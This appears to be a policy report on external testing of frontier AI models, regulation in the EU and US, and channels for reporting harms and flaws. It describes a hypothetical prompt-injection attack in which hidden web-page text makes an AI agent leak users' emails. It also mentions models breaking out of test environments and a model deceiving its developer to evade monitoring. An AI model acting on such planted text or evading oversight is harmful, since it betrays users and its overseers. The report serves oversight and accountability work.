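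The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make developers respond more consistently. A developer could put much of this into its contracts with evaluators now, without waiting for a law. The deadlines below are only suggestions:

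1. **Acknowledge.** The developer confirms within two working days that it has received the finding and understands it. If it can't reproduce the problem, it asks for help straight away.
2. **Assign.** It names one person who is responsible for the response and has the authority to delay a launch or restrict a model. For severe findings, a board member or someone else outside the product team gets a copy.
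3. **Decide.** Within ten working days, or much sooner if people are already at risk, it chooses to repair the problem, restrict the model, withdraw it or accept the risk. It gives the evaluator its reasons in writing.
4. **Repair.** It makes the change and checks for the same fault in its other models, including those that only its own staff use. If the repair will take weeks, it restricts the dangerous use in the meantime.
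5. **Retest.** The original evaluator, or another outsider if that evaluator has no time, tests the version that people will actually use. The test includes new variations as well as the original examples.
6. **Publish.** The developer announces the finding, its decision and the result of the retest, and credits the evaluator.

Much of this can fit into a normal launch schedule. OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that would help people evade checks on DNA orders, and SecureBio still delivered its final report 18 days after it first got access.

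A developer's decision on a finding needs a written reason because vague concerns are easy to dismiss. Before the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI's testers thought something was slightly off, and the company launched anyway. If OpenAI had been required to respond in writing, someone would at least have had to explain why the good test results outweighed the testers' concern. Accepting a risk can still be reasonable, such as when the fault is minor and fixing it would make the model refuse many harmless requests. But when the possible harm is severe, someone with no stake in the launch should approve the decision to accept the risk.

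Developers may be most tempted to skip the retest, because it can delay a launch after the engineers believe they have finished. Brundage and colleagues report that companies frequently update their systems without giving third parties access for a new assessment. The initial contract should therefore guarantee a second round of access. If an evaluator reported 20 prompts that got past a filter, the developer could train the filter to recognise those 20 without fixing the underlying weakness. For the retest, the evaluator should write new prompts that exploit the same weakness, and also check that the filter hasn't started to block ordinary questions.

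Findings about a developer's reasoning can go through the same steps. The repair might be a new survey or a stronger monitor, and the retest would be a second review. If the evaluator still disagrees, the developer should publish both positions together and state who made the final decision.

The developer could keep a public register with one entry per finding, including those it decided not to act on. If attackers could exploit a weakness, the developer can delay the entry until the repair is in place and leave out how the attack works. The entry would still give the date of the finding, the evaluator's name, the severity, the developer's decision and whether the evaluator has confirmed the repair.

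## What do laws and voluntary agreements require?

Developers can mostly decide for themselves whether to let outsiders test their models and what to do about the findings. A few laws now limit that freedom. Some require a company to test its own model. Others require it to disclose whether outsiders took part, and a company can comply by truthfully reporting that none did. Rules that require companies to use outsiders are much rarer. Illinois will have one from 2028, and the European Union's Code of Practice has one for the companies that signed it.

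| Instrument | Legal force | What it requires about outsiders | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Developer must evaluate its model but need not use outsiders. The European Commission can run its own evaluation | Duty from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign, a way to show compliance with the Act | Independent external evaluators, with two exceptions | July 2025 |
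| California SB 53 | Binding | Disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding | Similar disclosure to California's | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | Annual independent audit | Law from January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Hire an external auditor | September 2026, auditor by 31 December |
| US testing agreements | Voluntary | Give a government institute access before and after release | August 2024, expanded May 2026 |
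| US executive order on cyber testing | Voluntary for developers | Offer federal evaluators up to 30 days of early access | June 2026 |
| UK testing arrangements | Voluntary | Give AISI access to models | From November 2023 |

### The European Union

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate such a model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results. The article doesn't mention outside evaluators, and an explanatory passage in the Act refers to "internal or independent external testing", so a company could comply by doing all the testing itself.

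The Code of Practice is stricter. Companies can sign it to show that they meet the Act's requirements, and its safety chapter obliges them to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

1. The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable earlier model whose risks the developer already understands and considers acceptable.
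2. The developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't find any. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception makes sense for minor updates, because few evaluators are available and they should focus on models that might be more dangerous. But the developer makes the initial comparison, perhaps using its own quick tests. If those tests miss a new ability, no outsider gets the chance to find it. The second exception could matter most in fields such as chemical weapons, where specialist evaluators are scarce. A developer that uses either exception must justify it in its report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

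The Code also requires "appropriate" access for the evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that this can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, and that the Code doesn't specify what any of these involves. They match the three standards to their own access levels, which run from AL1 (mostly prompting) to AL3 (which includes the model's internals). Two companies could therefore both claim to provide appropriate access while one shares far more than the other. The meaning of "appropriate" may also change over time. If most developers start to offer AL2, the rest will find it hard to argue that AL1 is still best practice.

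After release, unless the first exception applies, signatories must also give a sufficient number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. This requirement could help evaluators who have no relationship with the developer, although the developer still sets the criteria for choosing among them.

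OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still requires Meta to evaluate its models, but Meta can try to convince the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

### Can Europe enforce this?

The Act's duty to evaluate began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

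The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission could then choose the question, run the test and state the conclusion without the developer's agreement. None of the American instruments in the table gives outsiders that much power over a company.

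The powers are only useful if the Commission is willing and able to use them. It needs staff who can draw out a model's full ability, and it may hesitate to confront American companies backed by their government. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile and notes repeated delays in implementing the Act. An early test will be how the AI Office treats a developer that claims an exception to the rule on outside evaluators. If it accepts a thin justification, other companies will learn they can do the same.

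### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and have annual revenues above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework, including how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures meant to reduce them. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

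A company can satisfy the disclosure rule by reporting that it tested its new model entirely in-house. This is useful because journalists and customers can ask why the company's rivals used outsiders and it didn't, but the model still hasn't been tested by anyone outside the company. A company that gave an evaluator three days could also report that a third party was involved. To judge how much that involvement was worth, readers would need to know how much access and time the evaluator had.

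Under California's SB 53, a developer's published framework can create a stronger duty than the law itself imposes. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own framework. A company that promises outside testing of every major model for biological risks must keep that promise, but if it promises only to consult third parties "where appropriate", there is little to enforce. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Legislators could have avoided this by setting a minimum for all large developers. An earlier draft of the bill required annual independent audits from 2030, but they removed the requirement before it passed.

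New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers above the same revenue threshold. Its final version closely follows SB 53 and also relies on disclosure. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents and higher fines for repeated violations, but neither requires a company to let anyone test its models.

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. This law alone may change practice across the whole industry, because the leading developers are unlikely to stop doing business in Illinois, and much of what an auditor would examine is the same wherever the customer lives.

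An audit is not a dangerous-capability assessment. An auditor who uses the company's own framework as the standard can confirm that the company ran every test it promised without finding out whether those tests were any good. Annual audits also suit a company's internal practices better than its individual models. Developers release new models so often that a yearly report on particular models could be out of date by the time people read it. Internal monitoring, security and the handling of warnings change too, but an auditor who returns each year can at least see whether the company has dealt with last year's problems.

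### The White House accord

The US federal government has no comparable law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The accord followed several incidents in which models had broken out of test environments or into other organisations' systems. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

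*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies agreed to four layers of protection. They will monitor their models' abilities and alignment, and an internal team will check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will also assess the controls, and an independent board committee will oversee everyone involved.

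Under the accord, the outside auditor has the narrow task of assessing "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. If a company intends its monitoring system to check 1% of what its AI agents do, and the system does check 1%, it is operating as intended, even though nobody looks at the other 99%. The developer still measures dangerous capabilities itself, because that belongs to the first layer. An auditor could also ask whether the controls are strong enough, but the company could reply that it had not agreed to that.

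The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December, officials met the signatories and the White House announced some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| By the end of | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | Engaged an outside auditor |
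| December 2026 | Announced a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for these controls |
| January 2027 | Tried to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The December announcement names SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX now owns. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting.

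Oddly, the companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have minimum standards, so at first the auditor may have little to audit against. This could help if the auditor spots gaps in the standards before a company adopts them. But an auditor who helps to write the standards may later be reluctant to criticise them. It would be safer for the auditor to comment publicly on a draft and leave the writing to someone else.

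### What the accord leaves open

In the December statement, the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", which could cover much more than checking that controls work as intended. It could mean testing new models, watching the company's internal agents, or reading an annual report on both. Each company will presumably settle this in its own contract. If the contracts differ, six companies could all meet the deadline while their auditors do very different amounts of work.

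Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can therefore sign a contract on 31 December and hold its board meeting on 31 January without any findings to discuss. The auditors report to the board committee, and the accord contains no commitment to publish what they find. It also doesn't define independence. The AI Evaluator Forum's terms for embedded evaluators exclude firms that do significant other business with the developer, but the accord has no such rule.

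OpenAI has already presented its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. The accord's wording, "auditor or evaluator", allows this. But Apollo and OpenAI are still arguing about how much of a model's training Apollo may examine. If the arrangement counts anyway, a company can meet the commitment before it and its evaluator have agreed on what the evaluator may examine.

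The accord that Trump called "morally binding" carries no penalties, and he told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation and reports that the signatories and officials drew different conclusions from it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text allows the measures to be made law later.

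One clear advantage of a voluntary accord is speed. If the companies keep to the schedule, they will have auditors three months after signing, whereas Illinois's audits will start about a year and a half after SB 315 became law. The accord also includes Meta, which rejected the EU's Code. Without waiting for the government to ask, the companies could publish their auditors' contracts and at least a summary of each finding. Outsiders could then judge whether the accord was working, and legislators could copy the parts that worked.

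### Testing agreements with governments

The US government's testing institute made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. In May 2026, the institute, then still called CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may supply versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

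This access is valuable, but a company can choose not to sign an agreement. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House was still urging Meta to sign in late June. The government could use pressure and publicity, but it had no power to make Meta hand over a model.

Trump's executive order of 2 June created a second route, limited to models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the government's classified threshold. If it does, the developer can give federal evaluators access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the company doesn't have to wait for the tests to finish before it launches. A clause quoted by NOTUS expressly rules out using the order to create a compulsory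 licence or preclearance requirement.

Companies still have a reason to take part in government testing. Many sell to federal agencies, banks and defence contractors, and Tech Times expects cooperation to give them credibility with these customers. It would give them more if customers could find out what the government tested, but CBS News reported that the testing framework was still unpublished in September.

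Government testers can also come under political pressure. The institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some contact is normal, because the White House needs to know whether a model threatens national security. But political staff might influence which models the institute tests or how it describes the results. They could want a gentle report on a company the president likes, or a harsh one on a company whose chief executive has annoyed him. Such pressure would be easier to detect if the institute's scientists had to approve the final conclusions and the institute had to record any request to change them.

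Britain also relies on cooperation. At the AI summit it hosted in November 2023, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models. The government has since signed broader agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that include work on AI security. AISI has tested many of the most capable models under such arrangements, but it has no statutory right to demand access to them. When it could not properly test GPT-5.5's final safeguards, it had no legal power to delay the launch.

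These institutes have probably achieved more with voluntary access than a regulator with legal powers but no technical skill would have. Developers share sensitive models partly because they expect useful advice, and they might become more guarded if every conversation could lead to a fine. But a government can keep a cooperative testing institute and give another body the power to demand access when a developer refuses, which would change little for companies that already cooperate.

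### The rest of the world

Most governments have no frontier developer to negotiate with. The August 2026 survey covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier company, so it leaves out the United States and China. It examines what each has adopted or proposed on assessing risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty have adopted or proposed measures in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law.

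Self-assessment is the default for evaluation, and far fewer provisions allow an independent third party to do it. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The duties they do impose fall mostly on businesses that use or sell AI, such as a bank with a chatbot. The bank can check whether its chatbot gives customers bad advice, but it can't see the training data or test a version without safeguards.

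Several of these governments have set up bodies to study models, but almost none of those bodies can act on what they find. That may change, as Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the survey, and Brazil and Chile are working on laws of their own. A Kenyan law would still have to bind companies in San Francisco, and banning a popular model may hurt a small country's own citizens more than the developer. Countries would have a better chance of getting developers to comply if several demanded the same evaluation together.

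For now, people outside Europe depend partly on European rules, and the survey describes a disagreement about how much those rules help them. A developer writes separate documents for each market, so it can cheaply give EU officials full documentation and everyone else very little. But the Code's safety measures mostly apply to the model itself, and making a different model for each market would be expensive. If an evaluator working under the Code finds a fault and the developer retrains the model, people in Kenya will probably get the repaired version too. Kenya's officials may never see the evaluator's report, though, and if the developer accepts the risk instead of retraining, they may not learn that the risk exists.

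## How can affected users report problems, and what should happen next?

People who use a model, or who are harmed by someone else's use of it, run into dangers that evaluators had not thought to test for. They can usually report a problem to the developer within minutes, but they may never learn whether anyone read the report.

The channels open to them depend on what went wrong. Take four invented people:

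- Daniel asked a chatbot about his heart medication, followed its advice and ended up in hospital.
- Priya has never used the chatbot. A former colleague used it to write stories that falsely accuse her of theft, then posted them online.
- Marta sells appointment software to clinics. The software relies on the developer's model, and after an update it started cancelling the wrong appointments.
- Kenji is a security researcher. He found that hidden text on a web page could make the developer's AI agent send a user's private emails to a stranger, in about one attempt in five.

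### What the developers accept

Daniel can start a report most easily. Claude users can begin one by clicking the thumbs-down button on an answer, according to Anthropic's *Report a Concern*, and ChatGPT users can report a message from within the conversation. But OpenAI has also used thumbs-down clicks to train its models, so a user like Daniel may not know whether he has reported an injury or just marked an answer as unhelpful.

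The longer forms suit Daniel badly. OpenAI's *Report Content* asks users to report violations of the company's policies or the law, and to name the law if they can, but bad advice to a well-meaning patient may violate neither. The form in Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* offers categories such as violence and terrorism. Both resemble the forms social networks provide for reporting other people's posts. Anthropic also has an email address for safety issues, which would suit him better, although the company wants enough detail to reproduce the problem.

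Priya has trouble reporting the conversation that harmed her because she has never seen it. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* invites members of the public to report content that another user has shared publicly or that Claude has shown them. OpenAI accepts reports about shared conversations even from people who haven't signed in, according to its *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*. Mistral requires a web address, such as a link to the conversation. Priya's colleague never shared his conversation, so she has only the finished stories on another company's website. A developer could search its records for a matching passage and ban the account, but none of these channels seems designed for a case like hers.

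If she lives in Australia, she may do better to contact the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator. OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act* notes that the regulator helps people remove material such as cyberbullying of children and abuse of adults.

As a paying customer, Marta can contact business support. In Europe she can also, unlike Daniel and Priya, complain to the European Commission if she thinks the developer has broken the rules for general-purpose models.

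### The bug bounties

Kenji can try a bug bounty, a programme that pays people who report flaws. OpenAI (2026) opened one for safety problems in March. It covers agents that attackers hijack with planted text, which is what Kenji found. However, an attack must work at least 50% of the time to qualify, and his works about 20%.

A company does need to reproduce a flaw before paying for it, but that doesn't require a 50% success rate. If OpenAI's staff tried Kenji's attack 20 times, the chance of seeing it work at least once would be:

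1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 0.99, or 99%

An attacker could also do a lot of damage with it. If 10,000 people's agents read the page, about 2,000 of those people would lose their emails. OpenAI can still reward flaws outside its listed categories case by case, but a threshold that combined the success rate with the severity of the harm would make more sense.

The programme excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI pays for some of these in separate campaigns for selected researchers, such as its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). Between April and June, the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer all five biology safety questions could win $25,000. Anthropic has a form for reporting universal jailbreaks for biological threats at any time. Anthropic's *Safeguards* lists a model safety bug bounty and a page for reporting security vulnerabilities.

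### Twenty reports from Dublin

People who fill in OpenAI's content form should receive confirmation that their report arrived. OpenAI also promises to tell the content's owner if it takes action, but according to its *Transparency & content moderation*, it will tell the person who complained whether it acted only "as appropriate". For complaints under Britain's online safety law, OpenAI aims to finish its review within 10 business days. According to its *The UK Online Safety Act*, it will follow up only if it needs more information or has something to share.

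Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, created a ChatGPT account for Mimi, an imaginary 13-year-old girl in Dublin, and used it to report harmful content through OpenAI's web form for people in the EU. OpenAI answered one of the 20 reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*.

Twenty reports is a small sample, but the result is too lopsided to be bad luck. If each report independently had a 50% chance of being answered by OpenAI, the probability of 19 or more going unanswered would be 21/2^20, or about 1 in 50,000. But the outcomes may not have been independent, because all 20 reports came from one account, and a system that wrongly flagged Mimi as a nuisance might have ignored them all. CCDH also campaigns against technology companies' handling of harmful content, so it would be useful for someone neutral to repeat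 the test.

OpenAI may have acted on some of the 19 without telling Mimi. But a real 13-year-old who heard nothing would probably conclude that reporting is pointless, and she might not report the next problem, which could be worse.

The companies' published figures don't show how often this happens. OpenAI publishes data on notices from people in the EU, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes an odd way of calculating the typical response time for a broad category. The company takes the median of the subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each contains. If one subcategory had 1,000 reports with a median of 40 hours and another had two reports with a median of 1 hour, the published figure would be 20.5 hours. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai subject to that law. Both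 reports deal with moderating content and accounts, so neither would show how often a complaint led a developer to change its model.

### Eight criteria from the United Nations

Other industries have handled complaints for much longer. Principle 31 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights sets eight criteria for complaint mechanisms outside the courts. The UN Human Rights Council's *Piloting Principles for Effective Company-Stakeholder Grievance Mechanisms* (2011) describes the five pilot projects that the criteria grew out of. *Effectiveness criteria*, guidance from the oil and gas industry association Ipieca, calls them the benchmark for such mechanisms. The table applies the criteria to the channels that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral offer.

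| Criterion | What it asks | How the channels do |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Do people trust it, and is someone accountable for fair treatment? | Weak. The company judges complaints about itself |
| Accessible | Can everyone who needs it find it and use it? | Good for users, poor for people like Priya |
| Predictable | Are the steps and the timing clear? | Mixed. OpenAI gives a target of 10 business days in Britain and Australia |
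| Equitable | Can complainants get the information and advice they need? | Weak. The developer has the records and the experts |
| Transparent | Do complainants hear about progress, and can the public see how well it works? | Weak |
| Rights-compatible | Do the outcomes respect human rights? | Unclear. Removing content or banning an account does little for someone already in hospital |
| A source of learning | Does the company use complaints to prevent more harm? | Unclear from outside |
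| Based on dialogue | Does the company consult the people who use it? | Weak. A form mostly works in one direction |

Language is another barrier. In *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, OpenAI asks people to write in English if they can. If they can't, the company translates the message and replies in English.

Developers could object that these criteria would work for a company with a few thousand neighbours but not for one with hundreds of millions of users. The objection is fair for dialogue, because OpenAI can't negotiate with everyone who dislikes an answer. The company could still consult patients' groups or teachers about the forms. The other criteria don't need long conversations. A reference number, a deadline and one sentence about the outcome would have been enough for Mimi.

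AI companies aren't unusually bad at handling complaints. A report to the UN Human Rights Council found that few complaint mechanisms not run by governments worked as intended. The usual remedy is to let people take their complaint to someone outside the company.

### What Californians can report

California's SB 53 gives people two ways to report problems. When developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a way for people to contact them, though the law doesn't require them to reply. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must also accept reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and the public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where people can now submit these reports confidentially.

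The definition is very narrow. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an incident counts if one of these things has happened:

1. Someone accessed, changed or stole a model's weights without permission, and this led to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk came true. The law defines such a risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.
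3. A developer lost control of a model, and this caused death or injury.
4. Outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, a model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

None of the four invented people could report their problem this way. Even the Hugging Face attack might not qualify. It injured nobody, so unless it did enormous damage, someone would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and made a catastrophe more likely.

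A high threshold is reasonable because a small state office can't investigate every bad answer from a chatbot. The treatment of public reports that do meet the threshold is harder to defend. The office "shall" review reports from developers, but it only "may" review those from the public. From January 2027 it must publish anonymised totals each year, but these cover only the incidents it has reviewed, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. Public reports that the office doesn't review will therefore be left out of the statistics.

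The reports are exempt from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state can pass them to the governor and legislators, but that companies' trade secrets may be blacked out. Some secrecy is sensible when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. The office could still tell people who file reports whether it has opened an investigation.

### Complaint rights in Europe

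The EU's AI Act gives people a broader right. Article 85 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*) lets anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, even if nobody has died. These authorities can inspect a company's documents, data and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

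People can use an online form to complain about AI systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises itself. They must give their name and contact details, and they get a reference number. The office tells them if the complaint is outside its remit. With their consent, it may forward the complaint to a national authority.

However, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, including the duty to evaluate the most advanced ones. Only businesses that build on a model can complain about breaches of these articles, through the channel described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Marta could use it if the developer hadn't given her the technical information the Act requires. She would have to explain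 why she qualifies and support her allegation, preferably with documents.

Kenji may be the most likely of the four to notice that a developer's safety tests were poor, but he can't use either form to report it. The AI Office also has an anonymous whistleblower tool, but it is for people with a professional connection to an AI company, which an independent researcher may not have. Letting researchers use Marta's channel would be an easy improvement, and the requirement to provide evidence would already discourage frivolous complaints.

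The EU's Digital Services Act, a separate law on online services, may soon matter more to ordinary users. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so the law's strictest rules apply to it. The threshold for that designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search feature has about 186 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*.

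### When the developer must report

Developers also have to report some incidents to governments. Under SB 53, they must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The EU's Code of Practice covers much more. The text on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website sets these deadlines for a first report, which apply even if the company only has good reason to suspect that its model led to the harm:

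| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days of doing so. The final report must include the root cause, with the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them.

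Daniel's stay in hospital could count as serious harm to his health. But the 15 days begin only when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. If an automated filter discards his complaint, that may not happen for months. A developer with a poor complaints system therefore learns of fewer incidents to report and can look safer than a competitor that reads its complaints. The Code partly deals with this by requiring companies to look for incidents in police reports, the media and social media posts. Companies must also tell users and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the company or the authorities.

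Businesses can have their own reporting duties under Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires companies that provide high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the aims as warning authorities early about harmful patterns and holding companies accountable. If Marta's software decided which emergency patients a doctor should see first, her company might have to report a failure even if the fault lay in the developer's model. She would then need the developer's help to explain what went wrong.

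### A standard report for flaws

Kenji has the opposite problem to Daniel. He has a lot of evidence and several companies that might need it, because the same hidden text could work on other developers' agents. A flaw report is a structured account of a reproducible problem, and a standard format would let him write one version for everyone. It could contain:

- the product, model version, settings and date
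- the exact text on the web page and the user's request
- the number of attempts and successes, such as 20 out of 100
- what an attacker could do with the flaw, and to whom
- other products on which he tried it, with the results
- who else knows, and when he plans to publish.

A developer could sort such reports quickly and test them without asking for missing details. Staff could also use the success rate to judge a flaw like Kenji's by its likely damage, instead of rejecting it for falling below a 50% cut-off.

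Companies shouldn't expect the same from Daniel. He may not have saved the conversation, and the model might give a different answer if he asked again. He should only have to describe what happened to him on the form, and the company should investigate. California's portal has a small flaw here because the law requires reporters to explain why their incident qualifies, which is a question for the state's lawyers.

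### Protecting people who look for flaws

Kenji's experiments look like an attack to a developer's security system, so the company could suspend his account or threaten to sue him. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the "safe harbours" that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 to protect good-faith evaluators from both. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. A technical one keeps their accounts open while they test.

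The law offers little help for now. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but it gives organisations that evaluate models no protection from retaliation, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Anthropic reserves the right, after a warning, to suspend users who frequently provide clearly illegal content and to stop processing notices from people who often send clearly unfounded ones. These rules are reasonable against spam, but a researcher can't be sure beforehand how a company will classify an unusual experiment.

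The main objection to safe harbours is that a criminal could also claim to be a researcher. Strict conditions would make this harder. They could require researchers to use only their own accounts and data, stop once they have demonstrated the flaw, and give the company time to fix it before they publish. Someone who steals a stranger's emails would lose the protection immediately.

It is less clear who should decide whether a researcher kept to the conditions. If the company decides alone, it can withdraw the protection from anyone whose findings it dislikes. Ziosi and colleagues list enforcement and incentives among the unresolved questions. Appointing an independent arbitrator whom the company and the researchers both accept in advance would be an inexpensive way to start.

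### Telling the other developers

After Kenji tells one developer about the flaw, the others remain exposed until somebody tells them too. Ziosi and colleagues draw on Longpre and Appel (2025), among others, for the idea of sending reports about flaws in AI applications to central bodies. Regulators and civil society groups could then spot patterns that no single company would see. A central body could also alert every developer with a similar agent to the flaw Kenji reported, along with businesses like Marta's that build on such agents.

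A central collection of unrepaired flaws would be a valuable target for hackers. The body could reduce this risk by sending each developer only what it needs to test its own product, and by deleting the attack details once the flaw is repaired. Developers might also fear revealing their weaknesses to competitors. The body could leave out the name of the first company affected, since the others only need to know what to test.

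Public databases of AI harm include the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Ziosi and colleagues point out that contributing to them is voluntary and that their data are hard to combine. The databases are useful for finding examples, but a rise in entries could mean that AI is doing more harm or just that journalists are paying more attention. A flaw that hasn't hurt anyone yet, like Kenji's, may not fit in an incident database.

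### A million reports

Even a developer that wanted to answer everyone would struggle to spot the urgent cases. Suppose a developer receives a million reports in a month, of which 1,000 are serious. Its automated filter catches 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Serious | Not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on to staff | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Set aside | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
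| All reports | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 reports that reach the staff, or about 8%, are serious. The filter wrongly passes on only a small share of ordinary reports, but there are 999 ordinary reports for every serious one, so the ones it wrongly passes on outnumber the serious ones.

The filter is still well worth having. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each report, six hours a day and 20 days a month, would get through 720 reports a month. At that rate, about 15 people could handle everything the filter passes on, but reading all one million reports would take nearly 1,400 people.

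The developer could make the filter more sensitive. If it caught 99% of the serious reports but wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would miss 10 serious reports instead of 100. The staff would receive 990 + 49,950 = 50,940 reports and need about 71 people. Catching 90 more serious cases a month would justify 56 more salaries if "serious" means that someone might die, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can afford them. Someone other than the product team should set the filter's sensitivity, because the company's budget includes the costs but not most of the benefits.

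### Urgent cases

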